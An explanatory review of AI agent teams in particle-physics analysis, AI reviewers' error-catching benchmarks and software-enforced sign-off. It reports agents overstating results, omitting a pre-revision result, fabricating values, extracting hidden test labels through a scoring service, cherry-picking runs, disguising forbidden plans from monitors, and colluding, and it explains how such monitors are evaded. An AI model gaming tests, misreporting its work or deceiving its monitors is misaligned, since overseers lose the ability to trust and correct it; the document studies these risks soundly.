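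In the Higgs analysis, the agents wrote their own test of how well each fit described the data. The test was faulty and gave a p-value of about 0.99 every time, which made every fit look near-perfect. An agent eventually replaced it with a standard test, which gave 0.065 for the main fit, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the red flags that Moreno and colleagues list would have caught the error, because they cover fits that look too bad, not fits that look too good.

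The reviewers' overall contribution is harder to judge. Moreno and colleagues write that "the agent" replaced the faulty test, but don't say whether a reviewer had asked for this. They also don't say how many problems were found in each category, though JFC logs every verdict, so someone could work out the totals.

The agents often identified a problem without fixing it. Moreno and colleagues call this the agents' most characteristic habit, and the Z width is an example. Some fixes would have needed a study as long as the analysis itself, which JFC cannot make its agents carry out. The agents were also poor at inspecting images, and some figures that passed through the system were "fully nonsensical". The plot validator could not catch these because it checks plotting code and numbers, not the picture.

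### The Higgs result that changed after unblinding

The Higgs analysis looked for Higgs bosons that decay into two taus, one of which decays into a muon and the other into hadrons. The Standard Model predicts a signal strength of 1. The agents selected 27,240 events from CMS data recorded in 2012. JFC is described as autonomous, but the agents' prompt was more detailed than that suggests. It included instructions to sort the events into categories, fit all the categories together, estimate one background from data, and allow an uncertainty of 10 to 15 per cent on another.

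After the human approved unblinding, the first fit to all the data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents had taken the number of top quark pairs from simulation and allowed it to vary by an arbitrary ±35 per cent. They had also measured this background in a control region, but had not used the measurement in the fit. An agent noticed this and added it, and the result became 1.20 ± 1.13.

The physics case for the change is good. Top quarks nearly always decay into bottom quarks, so the agents had excluded events with an identified bottom-quark jet from the signal region. The excluded events formed the control region, where top quark pairs made up 56 to 80 per cent of the sample, depending on the category. The fit to these data put the number of top quark pairs at 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulated number. A smaller top quark background means more of the observed events can be signal, which raises the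 signal strength. Collaborations routinely constrain backgrounds in this way, and a measurement with an uncertainty of 12 per cent is better than a guessed uncertainty of 35 per cent.

However, blinding exists to prevent changes made after seeing the answer, even sensible ones. The control region was open from the start, so the agents could have used it before unblinding. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have re-examined the background if the first fit had given 1.20. The first result was not a reason to make a correction, since 0.34 was only about half a standard deviation below the expected value of 1. Both versions agree with the published value, but the uncertainties are so large that any result between about −1.4 and 3.4 would too.

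The size of the change raises a further question. When a fit gains information and nothing else changes, its result typically moves by

typical shift = √(1.20² − 1.13²) ≈ 0.40

The actual shift was 0.86, about twice as large. Chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. That figure is rough, because the uncertainty of such a fit can depend on its result, but it is a reason to check whether anything else changed between the two fits. Outsiders could check this because the agents' code and its history are public.

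The review before unblinding should have caught the problem. Five reviewers and the arbiter had passed a fit with an arbitrary uncertainty on an important background, and the human had approved it. Moreno and colleagues call top quark pairs the "dominant" background, although in the agents' own letter on the measurement the dominant background is Z bosons decaying into taus. After unblinding, when the temptation to adjust an analysis is greatest, JFC cuts the panel to the critical reviewer and the plot validator. The full panel returns in the documentation phase.

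Under the ATLAS teaching slides, the missing connection would probably count as a strong reason for a change. STAR's rules would have required the agents to publish the original result as well. Moreno and colleagues give both the original result, 0.34, and the revised one, 1.20, in their main text, and recommend that a human check such a change. The agents' letter gives only 1.20 and presents the control region as part of the design. The change probably improved the analysis, but the second result was not blind.

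The agents also checked the fit with separate statistical software from CMS, which reproduced it almost exactly. This makes an error in the fitting program unlikely. The check used the same events and background model, so it could not show whether the background model was right.

### Limits of the evidence

JFC's blinding depended on the agents obeying an instruction. Moreno and colleagues describe no technical barrier between the agents and the hidden data. They also report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, such as those about font sizes in plots. Giving each agent only a few documents reduces that risk but does not remove it.

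Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement more carefully in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*. They told their agents not to use the published results of the study being reproduced, but did not block access to them, and call this "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". A human had to authorise any change to the frozen analysis. The agents got within about 2 per cent of four published values.

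In the main JFC runs, Claude Opus 4.8 filled every role, as analyst, reviewer and arbiter. The physics reviewer did not see the checklists, so their gaps did not limit its review, but it had the same training as the agents whose work it read. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of background, all its copies may overlook it.

The group ran each of these analyses once. As a small test, it repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, once each. GPT-5.5 gave a result near or somewhat above the Standard Model value and Fable 5 gave a negative one, but all three results, including the original, had large uncertainties and were compatible. One run per model is not enough to tell whether the models differ or the results vary between runs. Moreno and colleagues say the same prompt can lead to markedly different strategies or code.

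They also did not compare their results with a run that had no reviewers. They chose the number of review rounds and the members of the panel by judgement, and left a systematic test to future work. Several runs with reviewers and several without would show whether the panel makes results more accurate or mainly makes the notes more thorough. Humans also reviewed the analyses after the gate and went through further rounds with the agents, so the final results do not show what the agents achieved alone.

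### A physicist at every step

At about the same time, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Agentic AI*, using the same ALEPH data from 1994. They measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one direction. Claude and OpenAI's Codex wrote all the code, while physicists gave directions, reviewed the output and asked for changes. A physicist had to sign off on the event selection, the corrections for detector effects, the method of combining uncertainties, and the final figures and interpretation.

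The physicists also looked for specific problems. They compared the number of selected events with ALEPH's published numbers, and checked that the corrected result matched the original data when they put the detector's distortions back in. When they inspected the particles' directions, they found an excess at one angle and traced it to a region of the detector before continuing. JFC's agents struggled to inspect figures and might well have missed such an excess.

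Badea and colleagues' method makes it clearer who is responsible for each choice, and it can catch mistakes before later steps depend on them. But it takes up a physicist's time throughout the analysis. JFC requires human attention mainly at the gate and afterwards, when a person has to judge many choices at once. Neither group measured how many errors its method caught, so the two papers cannot show which is safer.

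Other groups give their agents less freedom. Moreno and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Gendreau-Distler and colleagues in which agents write and correct code for a Higgs measurement inside a fixed workflow. *LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to calculations of how quarks share a particle's momentum. The language model makes only certain choices, such as which range of data to fit, and fixed programs check its answers and do all the arithmetic. This prevents the model from inventing a number, though it can still make a poor choice. The results of four test analyses were consistent with published ones.

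One astrophysics system addresses two of JFC's weaknesses. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes agents that run on models from different providers, analyse the same data and then debate their results. Two models that fail in different ways check each other better than two copies of one model, although a debate can also lead them to agree on a wrong answer. The agents also work in restricted environments, so they cannot alter the gate or the review.

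### Tests against a hidden answer

Few published responses to JFC seem to exist. The most direct criticism came in May from Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*. They grouped JFC with projects that tested whether agents could complete an analysis, but did not check the analysis against a quantitative reference. These projects also had not shown that their elaborate arrangements of agents did better than an ordinary coding agent given the same task. In their June version, Moreno and colleagues called JFC and *Collider-Bench* complementary, and acknowledged that their own single runs were not a controlled evaluation.

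Collider-Bench contains ten tasks from four CMS searches. An agent reads the paper, simulates a particular hypothetical signal, applies the published selection and predicts how many signal events should appear in each bin. The score is the relative error

d = √[Σ(predicted − published)² ÷ Σ(published)²]

where each sum covers all the bins. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no events anywhere scores 1. Physicists working with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.33 or better on every task. Six agents then tried each task alone, three times, with a limit of two and a half hours. GPT-5.5 had an average error below 0.33 on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.7 on two. The agents were better at predicting how events were distributed among the bins than at predicting their total number, often because they used a wrong production rate.

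Faroughy and colleagues also used a language model to check how the agents had obtained their numbers. It flagged about 6 per cent of 364 runs as containing fabricated results, such as values typed directly into the code. Smaller models produced most of these. In one run, Opus 4.7 corrected simulation code that treated an invisible particle as visible, but ran out of time and submitted the faulty numbers. JFC's agents also found problems but left the results unchanged.

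Newer models have since faced a harder test, HEP-Ex-Bench, which appeared in November 2026. Its ten authors include all six from JFC. An agent develops an analysis on one simulated dataset and submits its code. The organisers freeze the code and run it on 10 to 40 other datasets, in which they have changed the true answer and the detector's behaviour. An agent that simply reports the known Higgs boson mass of 125 GeV will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV.

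For each dataset, the main part of the score is a penalty relative to an expert's analysis:

penalty = ln(σ ÷ σ_expert) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (result − truth) ÷ σ

Here σ is the agent's stated uncertainty. Suppose an agent misses the truth by exactly σ, so that z is 1. If it had stated half that uncertainty, the first term would have fallen by 0.69, but z would have doubled and the second term would have risen by 1.5. The net increase of 0.81 is the penalty for overconfidence.

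The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 60 per cent of the expert score over four tasks. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra reached 38 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31 per cent. Six of Gemini 4 Argon's sessions beat the expert on one task, calibrating jet energies. Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them, the opposite of the caution found in some ATLAS and CMS searches. Understating uncertainty is more dangerous because it can make an ordinary fluctuation look like a discovery.

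Results also varied widely between sessions. On a task to measure the mass and signal strength of the Higgs boson, Opus 5.5 scored 89 per cent in its best session and 49 per cent on average. JFC's single runs could therefore have been unusually good or bad.

Novák and colleagues also gave the agents three levels of guidance, from a bare description of the task to an expert's plan. On average across the five leading models, agents did no better with the plan than with a simpler explanation of the physics. This result casts some doubt on the value of JFC's written instructions, but it does not test JFC's reviewers, because none of the three levels included a review panel. Novák and colleagues leave testing frameworks such as JFC to future work, since it would probably need more computing than standard research subscriptions provide.

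## How well do AI reviewers find errors in research?

Moreno and colleagues did not measure how many errors JFC's reviewers missed, but other researchers have tested AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers, or collecting papers with known mistakes, and counting how many the reviewers find. The best systems of 2026 find roughly 70 to 80 per cent of planted errors. Different models often miss the same errors. Nearly all the tests cover only errors visible in the finished paper.

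### Benchmarks from 2025

In a late 2025 test, the best of five AI models missed most of the errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to rewrite passages of peer-reviewed machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 papers with one planted error each. The five models then listed the passages most likely to be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with the error among its top ten passages 39.1 per cent of the time and among its top three 19.2 per cent.

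*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on real errors. It used papers whose authors had withdrawn them from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and explained what was wrong. Each model could report up to five problems in each of 245 test papers, most of them in mathematics and physics. OpenAI's o3 did best. In 48 per cent of the papers, it reported the error that the authors had named.

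Two language models, o3 itself and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether each reported problem matched the authors' explanation, and a match counted only if both agreed. o3's catch rate depended heavily on the grader, and would have been 80 per cent with Gemini alone and 50 per cent with o3 alone. Both graders judged the reported problem to be real in only about 30 per cent of o3's reports.

By December 2025 false alarms were much less common, at least for mistakes with a clear right answer. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second call to GPT-5 tried to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 per cent of them.

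The researchers then examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them. The checker's precision, the share of its flags that were real mistakes, was therefore 83.2 per cent. To measure the catch rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that they had helped to write, and the checker found 60 per cent. If both rates applied to the whole collection, the average paper would contain about

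4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 objective mistakes.

This figure is rough. The 60 papers were not typical, since the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake in each, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human experts considered 86 potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those as serious. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a similar weakness in mathematics, where models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos.

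### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google tested whether more computing time would help AI reviewers find errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, which divides a paper into segments and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate agents review each segment with the whole paper available for context. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to check for invented papers or theorems.

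The test used 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2 per cent), and PAT, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7 per cent). A human checked every grade.

The test included so few errors that PAT's true catch rate on papers like these could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. The corrections and retractions were also public, and PAT's last agent could search the web. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web search because the models might have found the authors' explanations online. Jayaram and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test.

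They also offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. In these trials, PAT used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a follow-up survey, 11.6 per cent of 124 STOC respondents and 35.4 per cent of 733 ICML respondents said that PAT had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Only 56 per cent at STOC and 65 per cent at ICML called its feedback mostly or entirely factual, and respondents often complained that PAT had wrongly declared a proof incorrect. People who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, but the results suggest that authors will tolerate many false alarms to find a serious mistake.

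### Catch rates and false alarms in 2026

A reviewer can raise its catch rate by reporting more problems, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Two of the larger 2026 tests measured only the catch rate. One of them, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), planted errors in papers from eight fields, including experimental particle physics. The best system in the test, OpenAIReview, reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5 it found 71.6 per cent of the errors, compared with 59.8 per cent when the same model read each paper in one go. It found 85 per cent of the flaws in experimental design and analysis, but only 47 per cent of small changes to equations and numbers.

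OpenAIReview is also available to the public, and users' votes give a partial view of its false alarms. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike and classed 109 as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5 per cent of all comments, which is too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader should notice. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, but made 512 comments. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct.

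Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The AI reviewers also read an unaltered copy of each paper. The table gives the share of planted errors that each system caught, and the share of its flags on unaltered copies that were clearly false. "Short" instructions were a one-sentence request for a referee report, and "detailed" ones ran to almost 6,000 words.

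| Reviewer and instructions | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, short | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
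| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The researchers' own system, Skepthical, combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations and an agent that reads the cited papers. With only 471 words of instructions, GPT-5.5 came close to Skepthical's catch rate, finding 68.9 per cent of errors in astrophysics and 76.1 per cent in machine learning. However, 17 and 21 per cent of its flags, respectively, were false. Skepthical's main advantage over a well-instructed single model may therefore be that it wastes less of the reader's time on false flags.

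The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5's catch rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields. Detailed instructions also raised the catch rate, by amounts ranging from less than 1 point for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics to 40 points for Gemini in machine learning. Claude Code caught more than twice as many errors with detailed instructions as with the one-sentence request, using the same model and tools. In the astrophysics test, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and formulas when it had detailed instructions, and none when it had only the one-sentence request.

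More serious errors were sometimes harder to find. Excluding two small models that found almost nothing, the reviewers caught an average of 71 per cent of typos and repeated words in the machine-learning papers, but only 45 per cent of a more important group of errors. This group included contradictions between methods and results and references to evidence that did not exist.

These false-alarm rates are probably too low, because language models judged most of the flags. If a reviewer and the judges misunderstand a passage in the same way, a false flag counts as a real problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used human judges and found more mistakes by AI reviewers. In that study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They considered 82 to 86 per cent of the criticisms from three AI reviewers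 correct, compared with 92 per cent from the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 per cent from the worst. However, these criticisms also covered matters of judgement, such as whether a method was suitable, on which a reviewer can more easily be wrong.

### Do different models miss the same errors?

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how much AI reviewers' misses overlap. Six models running in OpenAIReview missed between 28 and 67 per cent of the planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, the share that all six missed would have been

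0.284 × 0.319 × 0.474 × 0.442 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent.

All six reviewers missed 16.7 per cent of the planted errors, more than twenty times the share that multiplying their individual miss rates would give. Some of these may not have been errors. When the researchers checked a sample of 40 planted errors by hand, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Some errors are also hard for any reader, so models can miss the same ones without having the same weaknesses. Either way, an extra reviewer adds less than multiplication suggests, as the shared-blind-spot formula predicts.

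Models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

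*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the effect as a number of independent votes. Nine models judged the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The standard formula gives

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. The figure applies to one judging task and would be different for research papers, but it is a warning against treating a unanimous panel as strong evidence.

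Shared errors can also make a model acting as a judge overrate similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had given the same one. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues connect this with a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that models recognise and favour their own text. A reviewer agent that runs on the same model as the analyst may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one, and it may prefer the analyst's text because it would have written something similar.

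### A fresh copy, another model or new information

A second AI reviewer could be another copy of the same model, a different model, or a model given information that the first reviewer lacked.

A fresh copy of a model adds little if it gets the same paper and instructions. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeat runs caught no additional errors, though he did not vary the setting that controls how random their answers are. PAT's better results suggest that extra calls to one model can help when each call has a different task. A fresh copy is also not influenced by the earlier conversation, but it has the same training.

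Adding a different model helps more. In Litvak's test, pooling all the general-purpose models raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 91 out of 100, and adding two commercial review tools raised it to 93. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, pooling six models raised the catch rate from 71.6 to 83.3 per cent. Pooling also increases the number of false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten problems per run and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, a person would have to check about 100 reports to find one critical error.

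Human reviewers differ from one another more than AI reviewers do. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 21 per cent of the pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 per cent for two different humans. Part of this gap probably arises because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each and may have concentrated on the most obvious problems, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46 per cent of the points that the humans had made. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had not been raised by any human reviewer, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of those to be correct.

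New information helps an AI reviewer when the model does not already know the answer. The reviewer Skepthical always reads the cited papers. In astrophysics it caught 47 per cent of the planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, reading the cited papers gave Skepthical no advantage.

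Letting the model run code had a similar effect. With the same model and detailed instructions, Claude Code's tools raised the catch rate in the astrophysics papers from 79 to 91 per cent for numerical errors and from 55 to 71 per cent for mathematical ones. The tools made no clear difference in machine learning, where there were fewer statements to check.

Different methods of checking can also make reviewers nearly independent in which errors they catch. Skepthical caught 80 per cent of the numerical errors in astrophysics, and the correlation between its catches and Claude Code's was about 0.04. Together they would miss roughly 2 per cent of these errors. However, this is a single favourable comparison based on 45 errors, and the correlation across all types of error was higher, at 0.27.

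### Reading a paper and inspecting the code and data

Some fatal errors cannot be found by reading the paper. Zhang and Abernethy excluded papers withdrawn because of a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or another problem that the manuscript probably could not reveal. The catch rate of about half in their study therefore applies only to errors that a reader had a chance of finding.

The scripts that AI reviewers write have the same limit, because they work with the numbers printed in the paper. A script can catch a table whose percentages add up to 104, but not an analysis program that counted some events twice, if every later number follows correctly from the wrong count. LHCb's false electrons would also have been hard to find from the published paper alone.

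Readers also struggle to notice what is absent. All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were deletions. In one, he removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before starting it) and about whether it reported every measure and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the best one, but no reviewer raised this possibility. Someone with the project's files could have looked for any unreported analyses.

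The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study had access to code for the 74 per cent of papers that came with it. In one paper on simulating molecules, a reviewer found that the program passed a matrix to a standard equation solver without checking whether the solver could handle it, and ran a small test showing that the program could crash. The manuscript presented the method as usable without adjustment, so reading the text alone would probably not have exposed the fault. However, the scientists also found that AI reviewers lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files. The study did not measure what share of code errors the reviewers caught, because nobody had planted errors in the code.

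Reviewers can also look for flaws before an experiment begins. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests models on proposals for machine-learning experiments, some of which contain a planted flaw. Correcting a flaw takes less work at this stage, but the reviewer cannot know whether the code will follow the plan.

None of these benchmarks measures how many planted errors a reviewer finds in the code or data behind a paper. Reviewer agents in a research pipeline could have access to all the code and data, so the published catch rates may underestimate the share of errors they would find. The rates could also overestimate it, because a pipeline produces far more files than a paper has pages.

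### Agents judging their own experiments

An agent that runs an experiment has its code and data, but it may still misjudge the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. The human method, which the agents had never seen, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but both overstated their results in their write-ups.

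Epoch AI could recognise the exaggeration because it had a number to compare with the agents' claims. Most research has no such number, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used expert judgement. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results and clearly rejected both. A second model with a different set of tools failed in the same ways.

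Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. But unlike the AI reviewers above, these reviewers had already worked on the same question, so they could tell whether the agents had answered it or had only produced experiments that ran correctly.

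## Which parts of the staged sign-off can be built into a team of research agents?

In a team of agents, software can already enforce five parts of the staged sign-off: an agreed plan, frozen code and documents, withheld results, a binding verdict, and a record of changes after unblinding. It can also supply reviewers from outside the team, but nobody seems to have measured how much such reviewers improve a research pipeline. Wide circulation and the final signature still depend on people.

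Enforcing a step means making it impossible to skip. A program can check that a plan existed before the experiment began, but it can't check whether the plan was good.

| Element | How software can enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan | Store it under a permanent identifier before any result exists | Enforceable now |
| Frozen code and documents | Accept only the exact files that reviewers approved | Enforceable now |
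| Withheld results | Keep the data under an account that agents cannot read | Enforceable now |
| Reviewers outside the team | Start separate agents, preferably on different models | Possible but untested |
| Binding verdict | Block the next stage until the work passes | Enforceable now |
| Wide circulation | Send the draft to many agents, though copies of one model read alike | Dependent on people |
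| Named signatory | Require a login that no agent holds | Dependent on people |
| Record of changes after unblinding | Write every result to a log that agents cannot edit | Enforceable now |

### The plan, the code and the record

Under the CMS rules of 2011, a team presented its proposal to the conveners before starting work. A written plan also fixes what will count as success before anyone has seen a result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that work under a similar rule. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and look for training methods that stop small language models from behaving badly, for example by deceiving users. Before training a model, an agent writes a "mini-paper" that explains the method, data and settings but contains no results. The system locks this text and later posts it beside the scores, so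 the agent cannot rewrite its reasons to suit the outcome.

A monitor running on the same model then checks that the code follows the rules, such as a ban on using test data. A second monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. Approval covers only that exact code, so the agent needs a new approval if it edits a line. The scoring program rejects any method without approval.

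In the agents' procedure, a monitor can compare the code for every method with its description, even when there are hundreds of methods. This goes further than review by an ARC, which relies mostly on the analysis note.

Software can identify the approved code by its fingerprint, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint. To be useful, the fingerprint has to cover the settings, the list of data files and the software versions as well as the code. The team should also record which version of each language model it used for the review, because the company that runs a model may replace it.

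The conveners' experience is harder to give to agents. Conveners know which ideas have failed before, what other teams are doing and whether a question is worth the effort. Moreno and colleagues point out that collaborations do not publish their internal reviews, so models have probably had little chance to learn which mistakes experienced reviewers look for in each kind of analysis.

A record of changes needs protection from the agents whose work it describes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, kept their agents' logs outside the sandboxes, the restricted environments where the agents worked, so that no agent could delete them by accident. But readers may still not see what a complete log contains. The agents' letter on JFC's Higgs measurement gave only the second result, although the first was on record. Software could prevent this by generating the results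 table in every draft from the log. A person would still have to judge whether a change corrected a mistake, as STAR's rules allow, or was an improvement that someone thought of after seeing the result.

### Withheld results

Physicists who hide a signal region usually have to trust their colleagues not to look, but with agents, access permissions can replace that trust. Chen and colleagues kept their final test data under a separate user account that the agents' account could not read. An agent submitted a trained model and received only overall scores on other tests. Agents also can't learn a result from informal conversation unless someone gives them access to it.

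With separate accounts, a team of agents could also keep calibration experts out of the blind analyses, as STAR did, without losing their expertise. It could give one agent access for calibration and start another without that access to do the analysis.

This advantage disappears if the pipeline relies on instructions, as JFC's does. It can also disappear when the file is locked but agents can ask questions about its contents. Wen and colleagues saw this with nine agents trying to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's labels. The score ran from 0, for a model no better than the weak one, to 1, for a model as good as one trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five.

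The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes and put them behind a remote scoring service that the agents could use without limit. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others extracted the labels. An agent can submit its answers, change one of them and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is correct. In a test of 4,000 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by 0.025 percentage points, enough to show in a percentage score given to two decimal places.

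Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used the same tricks but planned their submissions more carefully. File permissions cannot hide an answer that agents can work out for themselves. When agents had to judge whether programs were correct, they ran the programs to find out. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

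Agents therefore need two sets of test data, much as physicists need control and signal regions. They can practise on one as often as they like, and nobody scores anything on the other until the work is finished. Chen and colleagues' agents saw scores from several practice tests and tried roughly 150 methods for each kind of bad behaviour. If all 150 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. Real methods differ in quality, so this bias is smaller, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it exists.

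People can also spoil a test by using it to make decisions. Chen and colleagues used the hidden test to choose among their leading methods, so it was no longer an independent check on the method they chose. They relied instead on a separate audit, in which another model held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### Reviewers and verdicts

A pipeline can add an outside reviewer with one more call to a model, whereas a collaboration needs weeks of a physicist's time. But the new agent may miss the same errors as the analyst. In Chen and colleagues' system, the same model, Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, checked the code and decided whether suspicious runs had involved cheating.

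Agents may also try to deceive their reviewers, which is rare in physics. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to pass review, and none of those eight reached the top three for its task. The 39 runs are only the detected cases, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, so a second agent's approval is not always an independent opinion.

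Software can make a verdict as binding as an ARC's, and JFC already does. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test outside physics which suggests that hard blocks can help. Each agent represented a different user in tasks such as placing a group food order. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. That block only made agents read messages, which is much simpler than judging research.

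Binding verdicts work best when a program can determine the right answer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents had no internet access, and a program screened every command before it ran to limit what they could do. They submitted their work to a shared copy, where an automatic grader checked it. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the computer could establish whether the mathematics was right, but there is no equivalent check for an experiment on training data.

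Where the reviewers are language models, a binding verdict turns their false alarms into delays. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a sound analysis, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

JFC's arbiter can overrule most objections, but then a single agent decides which errors matter.

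Anthropic's commercial tool for reviewing proposed software changes is advisory, so it neither approves nor blocks a change. According to Anthropic, several agents each look for a different class of problem, and a further step tests their findings against the code's actual behaviour. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. InfoQ (2026) adds that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. Both figures are encouraging, but neither measures the share of real problems that the tool finds, and a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

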